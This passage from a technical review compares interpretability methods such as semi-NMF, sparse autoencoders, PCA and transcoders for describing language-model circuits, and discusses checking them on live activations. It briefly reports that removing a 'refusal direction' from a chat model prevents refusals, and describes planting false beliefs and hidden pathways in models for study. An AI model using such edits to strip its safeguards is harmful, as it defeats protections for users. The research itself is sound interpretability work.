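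*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* compares semi-NMF with two kinds of SAE, using the log ratio of similarities described earlier. Semi-NMF scored about as well as large public SAEs, and sometimes better. It also scored better than small SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of features. However, the public SAEs describe the MLP block's output, while semi-NMF describes the neurons inside it, and the log ratio depends on which activations are used. If all the activations at one site share a large constant part, every similarity is higher there. Raising average similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.6 cuts the log ratio from 0.51 to 0.29, although the difference between the two sets is still 0.2.

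### Steering with groups of neurons

The semi-NMF experiments on steering covered five layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. (The work on GPT-2 tested concept detection and the structure of the neuron groups.) The researchers compared four sources of steering vectors:

| Source | Training data | Vectors tested |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF on neurons | 200 sentences about 20 concepts | all 100 components |
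| Small SAE on neurons | the same 200 sentences | all 100 features |
| Public SAE on the block's output | a broad corpus | 100 random features |
| Difference in means | 72 sentences with a concept and 72 without | one vector per concept |

The last method subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences that express the concept. It is supervised, since someone has to name the concept first.

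The researchers amplified one vector at a time while the model continued the words "I think that". They tested seven strengths and both signs of each vector, sampling eight continuations per setting, or 112 per vector. They set the strengths by how far the vector shifted the model's predictions, so that a method could not score higher merely by making larger edits. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The main score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is lower than the ordinary average when the ratings differ. For example, a continuation rated 2 for the concept and 0.5 for fluency scores 0.8, while the ordinary average would be 1.25. The researchers kept the result from each vector's best setting.

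Semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE at every layer tested, and often matched or beat the difference in means. In early layers, all the methods were better at expressing a concept than at keeping the text fluent, because a change there passes through the rest of the network. GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with people's ratings on a sample of 50 continuations.

The test is partly circular for later layers, where the researchers described each vector by the words whose scores it directly raises or lowers most. A vector that raises the scores of weekday names is labelled "weekdays", and then does well on the test if the model writes about weekdays. All the methods had this advantage, so it does not explain the ranking, but it makes the test results weaker evidence that a component represents the same concept when the model reads ordinary text.

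In the weekday experiment on GPT-2 Large, the neurons found only in one day's component always raised that day's score, by between 0.5 and 4.5, but they did not always lower the other days' scores. Thursday's neurons also raised the score for "Wednesday" by 0.6, and Saturday's raised the score for "Sunday" by 0.7. In the layer where the researchers counted shared neurons, the Saturday and Sunday components shared more neurons with each other than with those of the working days.

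A broader experiment applied semi-NMF twice to group components into parents and children. In Llama-3.1-8B, 46 per cent of the words the children promoted most were also among their parent's top 50 words, compared with 5 per cent for randomly matched components. The researchers conclude that the hierarchy belongs to the model and is not an artefact of semi-NMF. This conclusion is too strong, because the algorithm builds each parent to help reconstruct its children, so their effects should overlap anyway. Building parents from randomly grouped components would have been a stricter control.

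### Were the SAE baselines well chosen?

Both SAE baselines have a disadvantage. The features from the public SAEs were chosen at random, so they may concern anything from punctuation to a rare surname. The semi-NMF components came from sentences that a language model had written to express 20 concepts strongly, so they were more likely to represent topics that could plausibly follow "I think that". The experiment also measures the average quality of features, whereas someone who wanted to steer with an SAE would search for the best feature for a given concept.

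The small SAEs avoid the problem of unequal data, but they had only 100 features for the 14,336 neurons in a block of Llama-3.1-8B, so they lacked the large dictionary that is the usual reason for training an SAE. The researchers trained 252 of these SAEs and evaluated 2,520 checkpoints, but they report that light regularisation made too many features active at once and heavy regularisation meant many never activated.

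The methods also imposed different kinds of restriction. Semi-NMF kept 1 per cent of the neurons in each component but let a token use any number of components. One type of small SAE let a token use only 3, 5 or 10 features, but each feature could involve every neuron. We cannot tell whether semi-NMF did better because its coefficients were non-negative, because its components were sparse or because a token could use more of them.

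An SAE trained on the same neurons with a broad corpus would have helped to separate these explanations, and so would PCA on the same 200 sentences with the same mask on its components. The researchers left out PCA and ICA because earlier work had found them worse than SAEs in causal tests. The benchmark results in the next part suggest that leaving them out was a mistake.

The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that semi-NMF is a better choice than an SAE trained from scratch when there are a few hundred sentences and room for about 100 vectors. Someone who has recorded a single circuit is in a similar situation.

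### Regions of activation space

PCA, NMF and SAEs each use one set of directions for all states. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divided the residual stream into thousands of regions, using a mixture of factor analysers. Region i has a centre μᵢ and ten local directions, the rows of a matrix Wᵢ. A state in that region is

x ≈ μᵢ + zWᵢ,

where z contains its ten local coordinates. This resembles finding clusters of states and running PCA inside each one. A state near a boundary can belong partly to several regions. Shafran and colleagues trained models with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million states from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

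Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National". Its centre promoted words like "Museum" and "Championship", while its local directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Other regions covered a broad theme, such as film genres.

For one of their tests, they used a public benchmark in which a method must find the part of a state that carries a given piece of information, so that editing this part changes the model's answer as intended. Three tasks concern an attribute of an entity, such as its continent. The fourth concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The benchmark's published results include PCA and SAEs, which makes it a direct comparison of their causal usefulness. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

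| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
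| Llama-3.1, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

PCA and the SAE each win four of the eight comparisons. The SAE's largest lead is 3.6 points, while PCA leads by 13.0 and 8.7 points on multiple choice. The SAE had much lower reconstruction error in other studies, but this evidently does not guarantee better causal results. DAS, which learns its directions from the task's answers, is best in six of the eight rows, so none of the unsupervised methods finds all the information that an edit could use.

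The regions outperformed the SAE on every task and PCA on all but one. Some of this lead may come from the data, because Shafran and colleagues fitted the regions to the benchmark's own training examples but used large public SAEs. In an ablation on Gemma-2, using only the centres kept nearly all the accuracy on the three entity tasks but cut accuracy on multiple choice from 80 to 39 per cent. The state's broad location seems to encode a city's continent, while smaller variations within a region seem to encode an answer's position. This may explain why PCA does comparatively well on multiple choice, although the experiment did not test this.

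In steering tests on Gemma-2-2B, moving a state towards a region's centre had roughly twice the median score of steering with SAE features. On Llama-3.1-8B its median was about a third higher, though it did not lead at one of the two layers. The SAE test added a direction to the state x, while the regions test replaced x with (1 − α)x + αμᵢ, where μᵢ is the region's centre. This replacement also removes part of the original state, or all of it at α = 1, and some of the gain could come from that removal.

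Shafran and colleagues also estimated how much of each decomposition people could interpret. They weighted every term by its length and found an interpretable share of 0.96 for the regions and 0.29 for the SAEs, but they tested the two differently. An SAE feature passed if its existing online description fitted the context, so a poor description could make a good feature fail. A local movement within a region passed if the nearest states shared a theme that distant ones lacked. The shares also don't measure detail, so two interpretable terms may describe a state in less detail than the interpretable terms among sixty.

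A researcher can write a run's trajectory as a sequence of regions and see where it crosses from one to another, which a single set of directions does not allow. With only a few hundred recorded states, though, the researcher could fit only a handful of regions.

### Circuits made of single neurons

A dictionary is worth fitting only if it gives a better description than the original units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenges the assumption that it does so for MLP neurons. The researchers looked for the smallest circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that could match a verb to its subject, using several kinds of units: neurons, block outputs, the residual stream and SAE features.

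They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which are mixtures of neurons. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

When the researchers ranked components with integrated gradients, circuits built from neurons had to be somewhat larger than those built from SAE features. Relevance patching closed this gap for SAEs trained on the same blocks, and it needs one backward pass where their version of integrated gradients needed ten. About 200 of the model's 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores, and that 200 counts the same neuron at two token positions as two components.

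The comparison favoured the SAEs in one respect, because anything an SAE failed to reconstruct could be added to the circuit as an extra part if it seemed important enough. Neurons don't need this extra part, since they leave nothing out.

Besides subject–verb agreement, the paper examines two-step reasoning. To name the capital of the state that contains a given city, the model must first identify the state. Small groups of neurons represented this intermediate step, and steering them changed the answer. Earlier work had found a similar circuit using learned features.

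Single units can be interpretable in other kinds of network too. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a recurrent network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, particular channels represent the direction of the planned move. Plotting these channels over time shows how the plan develops. PCA could make the plan harder to see by mixing channels for different directions into one component.

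Components are still useful alongside attribution, because a list of 200 neurons does not show which neurons' activations rise together or when. One can select the neurons by attribution, use them as the columns of X, and then fit NMF or semi-NMF to see whether a few groups account for their activity.

### Transcoders and groups of features

An SAE rebuilds the same activations that it takes in. A transcoder instead takes in what an MLP block receives and predicts what the block returns. With r for the input, it minimises

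‖MLP(r) − b − f(r)D‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(r),

averaged over the data. The penalty is the same as an SAE's, but the first term measures how well the transcoder imitates the block.

Each feature therefore has a vector that it reads with and another that it writes with. If feature i in one layer writes dᵢ to the residual stream, and feature j in a later layer reads with wⱼ, then the direct contribution of i to the input of j is

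fᵢ(r) × (dᵢ · wⱼ),

leaving out rescaling and any route through attention heads or other blocks. A PCA component has no reading vector, so there is no similar way to calculate from the weights what activated it. Semi-NMF on neurons falls in between. Its components consist of real neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are known, but each neuron's non-linear function has to be taken into account separately.

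Researchers use transcoders to build attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output. Such a graph can contain hundreds of features, many with similar meanings, so people often group them by hand before interpreting the graph. This gives a short list of parts much like NMF's, except that a person decides which features belong together.

### Time order and sudden switches

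SAEs ignore time order for the same reason as PCA and NMF, since their loss is also a sum over single states.

PCA and SAE coefficients behave differently along a smooth trajectory. If a state changes by a small vector δ, the PCA coefficients change by δDᵀ, which is never longer than δ. In an SAE that keeps only the 64 largest coefficients, a small change in the state can cause a large change in the coefficients. Suppose the 64th and 65th largest candidates have values of 3.01 and 3.00. A tiny change in the state can reverse their order, so one coefficient drops from about 3 to 0 and the other jumps from 0 to about 3. On a plot, this looks like one process ending and another beginning.

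If the state hardly moves when an SAE switches between two features that point in similar directions, the switch probably comes from the SAE's rule for choosing features. An L1 penalty with a ReLU avoids this particular jump because each coefficient changes continuously.

### NMF on SAE coefficients

The two kinds of dictionary can also be combined. Let F contain the SAE's coefficients, with a row for each recorded state and a column for each feature. Since SAE coefficients are never negative, plain NMF can factorise this matrix even when the original activations have both signs:

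F ≈ HG.

Each row of G is a group of features, and H shows how active each group is at each moment. Substituting this into the SAE's reconstruction gives

X ≈ b + HGD,

where D is now the SAE's dictionary. The rows of GD are therefore ordinary components in the space of the circuit's units, and one can ablate them or steer with them as before. The researcher gets a short list for one task, and can look up how each feature in a group behaves on a broad corpus.

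Applying NMF to SAE coefficients could also reduce the problem of features that do not recur across training runs. In the example with the dominant direction (1, 0, 0), the two features of each SAE always have equal coefficients, so NMF would put them in one group. Adding them with equal weights gives (1.6, 0, 0) in both runs, although no feature of one run matches any feature of the other. Consistent with this, Delisle and Tan cite a finding that the subspaces spanned by SAE features recur across runs more reliably than the features themselves. Fitting NMF to the coefficients of two SAEs and comparing the rows of GD would test this directly.

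The combination has two weaknesses. First, the second step does not recover what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Second, the squared error on F differs from the squared error on the states. Replacing one feature with another at a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the error on F, however similar they are, but adds only 0.1 to the error on the reconstructed states if their cosine similarity is 0.95. NMF may therefore use components to separate features that are almost interchangeable. Minimising the error on FD, while keeping H and G non-negative, would avoid this second problem.

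### Matching the description to the question

Reconstruction error alone cannot decide between these methods, since PCA does about as well as SAEs at causal localisation despite fitting varied text much less accurately. The choice depends more on what the researcher wants to find out:

| Question | Description to try first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| When do runs separate, and how far does the state move? | PCA | Its coefficients change smoothly and preserve distances within the chosen subspace |
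| Which ReLU neurons are active together? | NMF | Its components are groups of units that only add |
| Which neurons in a gated MLP work together? | Semi-NMF with sparse components | It accepts both signs and needs little data |
| Does a signal in this circuit also appear in unrelated text? | SAE | Its features come from a broad corpus |
| Which units does the behaviour depend on? | Neurons, ranked by attribution | They leave no reconstruction error |
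| How does one step of a computation lead to the next? | Transcoder | Its features connect a block's input to its output |
| Does the state jump between distinct kinds of activity? | Regions | Each has its own centre and local directions |

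## Checking the dictionary against live states

A dictionary can pass all the tests so far and still describe the circuit badly when the network is doing its ordinary work. The held-out runs usually come from the same source as the runs used to build the dictionary, so they share the same peculiarities. Testing the dictionary against live states requires recording the circuit's activations while the unmodified network does that ordinary work.

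### How recorded trajectories come to differ

Templated prompts keep most of the text constant. If every prompt mentions two people and a gift, the data contain nothing about how the circuit handles three people. The circuit may also change with the wording, as the prompt-specific circuits did.

Off-policy text can put a language model in states that its own writing would never produce. Even the model's own words are off-policy if it wrote them in reply to a different prompt. The states produced when a model reads documents and search results in actual use are live, even though the model did not write that text.

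A network that plays games has a similar problem if the recordings come from another agent's moves. If it departs from an expert's choices on 1 per cent of moves, only 37 per cent of its games (0.99¹⁰⁰) will still match the expert's after 100 moves. The rest include positions that follow a mistake, and recordings of the expert contain few of these. The CoinRun study avoided this problem by recording the agent's own play.

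Patched runs contain states that researchers have edited. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common edits: shifting a state by the mean difference between two classes, replacing it with its SAE reconstruction, and swapping part of it with DAS. All three moved the states away from their natural distribution. This can easily happen in the three-token run, where taking unit one's value from the first moment and the other two values from the last gives (2, 2, 2), a state the run never reaches. Patched runs are useful for testing components, but including them in X can add patterns to the dictionary that never occur in normal use.

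Averaging has the opposite effect because it removes real variation. If runs vary independently around a common path, averaging 100 of them cuts the variance around that path by a factor of 100. Truncated episodes omit whatever the circuit does at the end of a run, such as stating the answer. Finally, the recordings may come from a different version of the model, such as an earlier checkpoint or a copy fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) to make a behaviour easier to study.

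### Three kinds of failure

These mismatches can cause three different problems:

1. The live states contain known parts in new proportions.
2. The live states contain a part that the recordings lack.
3. The states are unchanged, but they affect behaviour differently.

The third can happen because the circuit is only part of the network. For example, the later neuron computes ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 2) and outputs 0, 1 and 2 over the three-token run. If a unit outside the circuit is inactive in every recording but lowers this neuron's input by 2 in live runs, the neuron will output 0 at every token. The circuit still passes through the same states, so no measurement of its activations could detect the change.

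### The expected error on live states

For PCA, a short formula gives the error on live data. Let μ₀ be the recorded mean, P the projection onto the components, and μ and Σ the mean and covariance matrix of the live states. With states written as columns, PCA rebuilds a state x as μ₀ + P(x − μ₀), which leaves the residual

(I − P)(x − μ₀) = (I − P)(x − μ) + (I − P)(μ − μ₀).

The first part averages to zero over the live states and the second is constant, so their cross term disappears when we average the squared length. The expected squared error is therefore

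tr((I − P)Σ) + ‖(I − P)(μ − μ₀)‖²,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the live variance outside the components, and the second comes from a shift in the mean.

Suppose a live run repeats the three-token run with (1, 0, 1) added to every state, giving (3, 2, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 3). The states still vary only along (1, 0, −1), so the first term is zero. The mean has moved by (1, 0, 1), at right angles to the component, so the second term is 2. The live variance is 4/3, so the unexplained fraction is 2/(4/3) = 1.5. The shift leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so comparing only the covariance matrices would miss the problem.

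NMF has no such formula, so one has to fit each live state separately, as with held-out runs. The table compares the two methods on single states, using the NMF components (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and the centred PCA component (1, 0, −1)/√2:

| State | Contents | NMF coefficients | NMF error | PCA coefficient | PCA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | recorded state | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
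| (2, 4, 2) | known parts in new proportions | 2 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (2, 2, 2) | both known parts plus (1, 0, 1) | 4/3 and 4/3 | 4/3 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, (2, 2, 2) is the sum of (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and an unrecorded part, (1, 0, 1). PCA gives this state a coefficient of 0, the same as for the ordinary state (1, 2, 1). NMF gives both known parts a coefficient of 4/3, well within the recorded range of 0 to 2, and rebuilds the state as (4/3, 8/3, 4/3). With both methods, only the reconstruction error indicates that the state contains a new part.

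The NMF coefficients always added up to 2 in the recordings and now add up to 8/3. This is a reason to examine the coefficients jointly, but it doesn't identify the problem, because the state (4/3, 8/3, 4/3), which contains only the known parts, has the same coefficients and no error.

In the middle row, PCA's error is 6, higher than for the state with the new part, because the recorded states lay on a line and (2, 4, 2) is far from it. A high PCA error can therefore come from new proportions alone. If NMF has found the right parts, its error better distinguishes new proportions from a new part.

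### A low-rank description on unfamiliar inputs

The closest experiment on PCA measured behaviour instead of reconstruction error. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten levels deep. Each model had to predict which bracket closes a pair that opened at least ten positions earlier.

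An attention head determines where to attend by comparing vectors called keys and queries. Friedman and colleagues recorded these vectors in the second layer on 1,000 training strings and applied a singular value decomposition, which amounts to uncentred PCA. They then ran the model with the keys and queries projected onto the top components. With four components, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings with bracket patterns seen in training. On unseen patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

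The top components captured coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. That seems to have been enough for familiar strings, but unfamiliar ones needed finer distinctions. At rank 8, the simplified model also failed at depths of 11 and 12 in cases the original handled correctly.

A second experiment used models that predicted the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues fitted the components on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one head at a time. Agreement with the original model was lower in the new languages, especially for closing brackets and repeated names. Simplifying one head to 16 of 64 dimensions cut agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and 61 per cent in the worst of the new languages. That head appears to be an induction head, which continues repeated patterns. Agreement was not clearly lower on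 more deeply nested Java, so unfamiliar inputs don't always cause a failure. All these models were small, and the tests changed one layer or head at a time, not a whole circuit.

### Text that the model did not write

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) studied how language models process their own text and other models' text. G. and Lindsey grouped the states of Llama-3.1-70B by quantities such as how surprising the latest token was, then averaged each group. The averages formed ordered curves in activation space.

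A control experiment kept the chat-tuned model and the conversation format fixed but replaced the model's replies with those of Qwen-2.5-3B. The curves for the two kinds of text occupied nearly orthogonal subspaces, so components that follow one curve would capture almost nothing of the other.

This striking result concerns only averages for a few chosen quantities, which may account for little of the total variance, so the full PCA subspaces could still overlap considerably. The replacement replies came from a much smaller model, so they probably differed in quality and style as well as authorship. Some of the curves may have little effect on behaviour, since steering along the curve for the model's own uncertainty hardly changed that uncertainty.

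G. and Lindsey also measured how spread out models' next-token predictions were, and found that chat-tuned models were more certain when reading their own replies than other models' replies. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. A pilot study on a small model could therefore miss the problem.

The model's certainty about how to continue a text depends on the prompt as well as on who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey took the opening of the model's own reply to "Describe haggis" and placed it after "Think of a food". The model was less certain about how to continue than after the original prompt, and the same happened in all eight subjects they tried.

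Off-policy text seems to make some tools only modestly worse. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) trains language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Replacing web text with the studied model's own reasoning in part of the training raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.274 over three random seeds. The web text and the reasoning also differ in subject and style, so authorship may not explain the whole gain.

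### Web text and chat

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, measured reconstruction error directly. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a collection dominated by web text, and the other used LmSys, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both datasets had the same chat formatting. Each SAE did better on its own kind of text:

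| Trained on | Tested on | Average active features | Unexplained fraction | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | chat | 57 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Web text | chat | 75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Web text | web text | 63 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Chat | web text | 71 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

The last column gives the increase in prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real state. On unfamiliar text, each SAE left about a third more variance unexplained than the other, despite using more features.

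The difference was larger for refusal, which chat models do and web text rarely shows. Kissane and colleagues computed a "refusal direction", the mean difference between states at the end of harmful and harmless requests. One feature of the chat SAE approximated this direction about as well as 32 features of the web-text SAE. Removing that feature's direction from the model also prevented refusals more effectively than removing the direction of the best web-text feature.

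The training data mattered more than the model version for approximating the refusal direction. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text did better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. This is evidence for matching the subject and type of text, but not for using a model's own text, because the replies in LmSys came from many models. The comparison covers only one small model, with one SAE for each combination of dataset and model version.

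*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested Gemma 2 SAE features that indicate whether a question can be answered, and found that they transferred inconsistently between domains. Within a domain, probes (simple classifiers trained on labelled activations) did better than the SAE features.

### Models fine-tuned for research

Researchers often fine-tune a model on narrow data to give it a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking, then study it as a stand-in for models that pick up such traits in ordinary training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 of these models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

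They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their states at each of the first five tokens. These differences indicated the subject of the fine-tuning, and adding them to the model's states produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data. An AI agent given this information and five prompts identified the general subject for 91 per cent of the models, while an agent given 50 prompts but not the information did so for 39 per cent. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace of this kind.

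In PCA, a constant difference of this kind shifts the mean, so a dictionary fitted to a narrowly fine-tuned model can have a high error on an ordinary model even if both models' activations vary in the same directions. In NMF, the difference could appear as a component that is active throughout every run, and a researcher might mistake it for part of the mechanism.

Minder and colleagues reduced the traces by mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Even one ordinary text for every ten specialised ones helped considerably. In Llama 3.2 1B, this nearly removed the traces, but the model learned the intended false facts less well.

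### Long runs that dominate the data

A few unusual runs can distort a fit even when the model generated all of them itself. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combined a mathematics model and a coding model by solving a least-squares problem for each layer. The solution depends on the recorded states only through XᵀX divided by the number of tokens, and uncentred PCA gets its components from the same matrix.

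Some of the mathematics model's answers got stuck in a loop and repeated until they reached the limit of 31,744 tokens. These were a small share of the answers, but their share of the tokens was several times larger. The states inside a loop also repeat, which concentrates the variance in a few directions.

With the loops included, the combined model did no better on 30 competition problems than a model made by adding the two models' weight changes. Without the loops, it matched the mathematics model. Yang and colleagues did not test PCA, but the same loops would pull PCA's leading components towards repetition.

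The loops were live states, since the model produces them in use. Removing them makes sense for a study of successful reasoning but would be a mistake in a study of how reasoning fails.

### From probes and SAEs to PCA and NMF

Some of this evidence applies to any dictionary because it concerns the states themselves. If another model's text or narrow fine-tuning shifts the states, PCA and NMF have to describe the shifted states too. How much their error rises depends on whether the shift lies within the span of their components.

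The results on SAEs apply less directly to low-rank methods. Kissane and colleagues suggest that SAEs leave out rare concepts because they have a limited number of features. Low-rank methods face a similar problem and have far fewer components. A ten-component dictionary fitted to one template will probably transfer worse than an SAE with 32,768 features, although none of these studies tested this.

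Results on probes carry over least to PCA and NMF. A probe is trained on labels, so it can fail by learning something that only correlated with the label in the training data. PCA and NMF use no labels, so this error can't occur during the fit, but a researcher can introduce it later by choosing a component because it separates two groups of recorded prompts.

### Four checks, in order

The checks need a sample of live runs. One can save the text the model generates in ordinary use, along with the full prompt, and later run both through the model to record its states. Apart from rounding, these match the states during generation if the prompt, formatting and model version are unchanged. A sample of about 300 runs has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case of something that happens in 1 run in 100.

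**Error on live runs.** One can calculate the reconstruction error for every live state and compare it with the error on held-out recorded states. A rare problem may barely raise the average. If (2, 2, 2) makes up 1 per cent of live states and PCA rebuilds the rest exactly, the average error is only 0.02, so it helps to look at the highest errors and where they occur as well. Reporting the squared error alongside the unexplained fraction is also useful, because the fraction can fall while the error rises if the live states have a larger variance. Running the model on the reconstructions then shows whether the error affects the output. Grant and colleagues point out that a change is harmless to the final behaviour if it lies in directions that the later computation does not use.

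If the error is low, the next step is to compare the coefficients in recorded and live runs. A component that is never active in live runs may be a product of the template. The comparison should cover combinations of coefficients as well as individual values. In the three-token run, one NMF coefficient always fell as the other rose, so a live state with both at 2 is new even though each coefficient took that value separately in the recording. A simple classifier can be trained to distinguish recorded from live coefficients. If it can still tell them apart on unseen runs, their distributions differ.

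One check is to fit a second dictionary of the same rank to some of the live runs, then compare the errors of the old and new dictionaries on the rest. If both errors are high, the live states are too varied for that rank. If only the old dictionary's error is high, the problem was the recordings used to fit it.

For PCA, let D and D′ be the old and new components, each with k rows of length one at right angles. Their overlap is

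‖DD′ᵀ‖² / k,

which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. Random subspaces of n units have an average overlap of k/n. Fitting PCA separately to two halves of the live runs shows how high an overlap to expect from sampling alone.

Two dictionaries can span the same subspace at one rank even when the new states contain a new part. Adding (2, 2, 2) to the three recorded states and refitting gives eigenvalues of 4 for the old direction, (1, 0, −1)/√2, and 1.5 for a new one, (1, 0, 1)/√2. At rank 1, the old and new dictionaries have the same component, so their overlap is 1. The new direction appears only at rank 2, so the comparison should include a few ranks above the original.

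Refitting NMF may not identify the new part either. A third component of (1, 1, 1) would explain (2, 2, 2) as well as (1, 0, 1) does. Deciding between them requires live runs in which the new part occurs without one of the old ones.

Only the causal test on live runs can detect the third kind of failure. In the example with the inhibited neuron, removing the component (0, 1, 1) at the last recorded moment lowers the neuron's output from 2 to 0. In the live run, the output is already 0, so the same removal has no effect. As in the tests on unrelated tasks, the researcher should compare effects at similar coefficients.

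Generated text complicates this test because an ablation that changes one word also changes the model's later input, so every later state may differ. To measure the immediate effect, one can keep the saved text fixed and compare the next-token predictions at each position with and without the ablation. A separate experiment can measure the effect on the whole answer by letting the edited model generate freely.

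### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to refit the dictionary on live runs. The researcher then has to name and test the new components, and loses the controlled differences between prompts that made the old ones easy to interpret. Live data may also include private conversations.

Combining recorded and live runs keeps some of the control. The weights of the two groups are a matter of judgement, though, and a rank that suited the recordings may be too low for the mixture. Another option is to keep the old components fixed and add new ones for what they miss:

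X ≈ H₁D₁ + H₂D₂,

where D₁ is the old dictionary and only H₁, H₂ and D₂ can change. The old names survive, but if an old component was a mixture of two parts, this fit cannot separate them.

*FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains SAEs on text generated by the model itself instead of external datasets. It used 100 million tokens for most models and 150 million for Llama 8B, far more than PCA on a small circuit would need. The generated text can stand in for live data only if the prompts resemble those in actual use.

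Refitting may also fail to solve the problem. Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting on unfamiliar inputs would help in some cases, but warn that a feature can be important and still account for little variance. PCA would then leave it out even if the data included it. Raising the rank could help, but it would add components to interpret. Factorising attributions could also help, though the dictionary would no longer describe activity alone.

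A researcher can also keep the old dictionary and flag live states that it fits badly. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of the error on held-out recorded states, this check will flag about three tokens in an ordinary 300-token run. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses smaller changes. The easiest remedy is to limit the claim to the kind of runs that the researcher recorded.

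### Why low live error is not enough

An average over live states can be misleading because it gives little weight to the few moments that decide an answer, as Yang and colleagues' combined model shows. Even with the loops included, it predicted almost the same next tokens as the mathematics model on that model's correct solutions, and matched it far more closely than the model made by adding weight changes did. Yet it did just as badly as the weight-addition model on the competition problems.

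Low error also does not show that an intervention works through the model's usual mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change normal behaviour, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to identify which successful interventions depended on them.

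They then asked whether the edited state's distance from natural states could identify interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway. One measure was a PCA residual, computed from the 30 nearest natural states. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", ranking interventions by this residual did worse than chance in every model. Those that succeeded through a hidden pathway were, if anything, closer to the natural states than those that used the normal mechanism.

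Liu and Chen got better results from a test on later layers. They held each neuron there within the range it had in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The test identified most planted pathways that pushed single neurons outside their usual ranges, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

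It is unclear how often this happens in models without planted pathways. In ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did in one demanding test that barred the search from using the main directions of the state.

### The case for artificial trajectories

Artificial recordings are still useful. Ordinary text rarely contains two passages that differ only in the order of two names, but a researcher can write hundreds of such pairs. If a component's coefficient changes within each pair, the order must be the cause, because nothing else in the prompt differs. In live text, the topic, sentence length and much else would vary too.

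Artificial runs can also supply pure states, which live runs may lack and which help NMF find a unique solution. A researcher can therefore fit the dictionary on artificial runs and test it on live runs.

Some behaviours are too rare to study without data or models built for the purpose. Harmful requests are scarce in web text, and Kissane and colleagues needed a set of them to define the refusal direction. Liu and Chen could score their methods only because they had planted the pathways themselves. Minder and colleagues consider narrowly fine-tuned models useful for evaluating interpretability methods, provided researchers make them more realistic.

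Neuroscientists have had the same experience with simple stimuli. Friedman and colleagues write that early retina studies used bars and grids. Later work with natural scenes led to many new findings. Some retinal neurons turned out to respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which no experiment with stationary bars could have shown.

Artificial trajectories can show that a circuit is able to represent a difference in a certain way, and that removing a component changes the answer on prompts of that kind. We need live runs to establish how often the component is active in use, how much of the model's ordinary behaviour depends on it, and whether the dictionary includes all the important parts.
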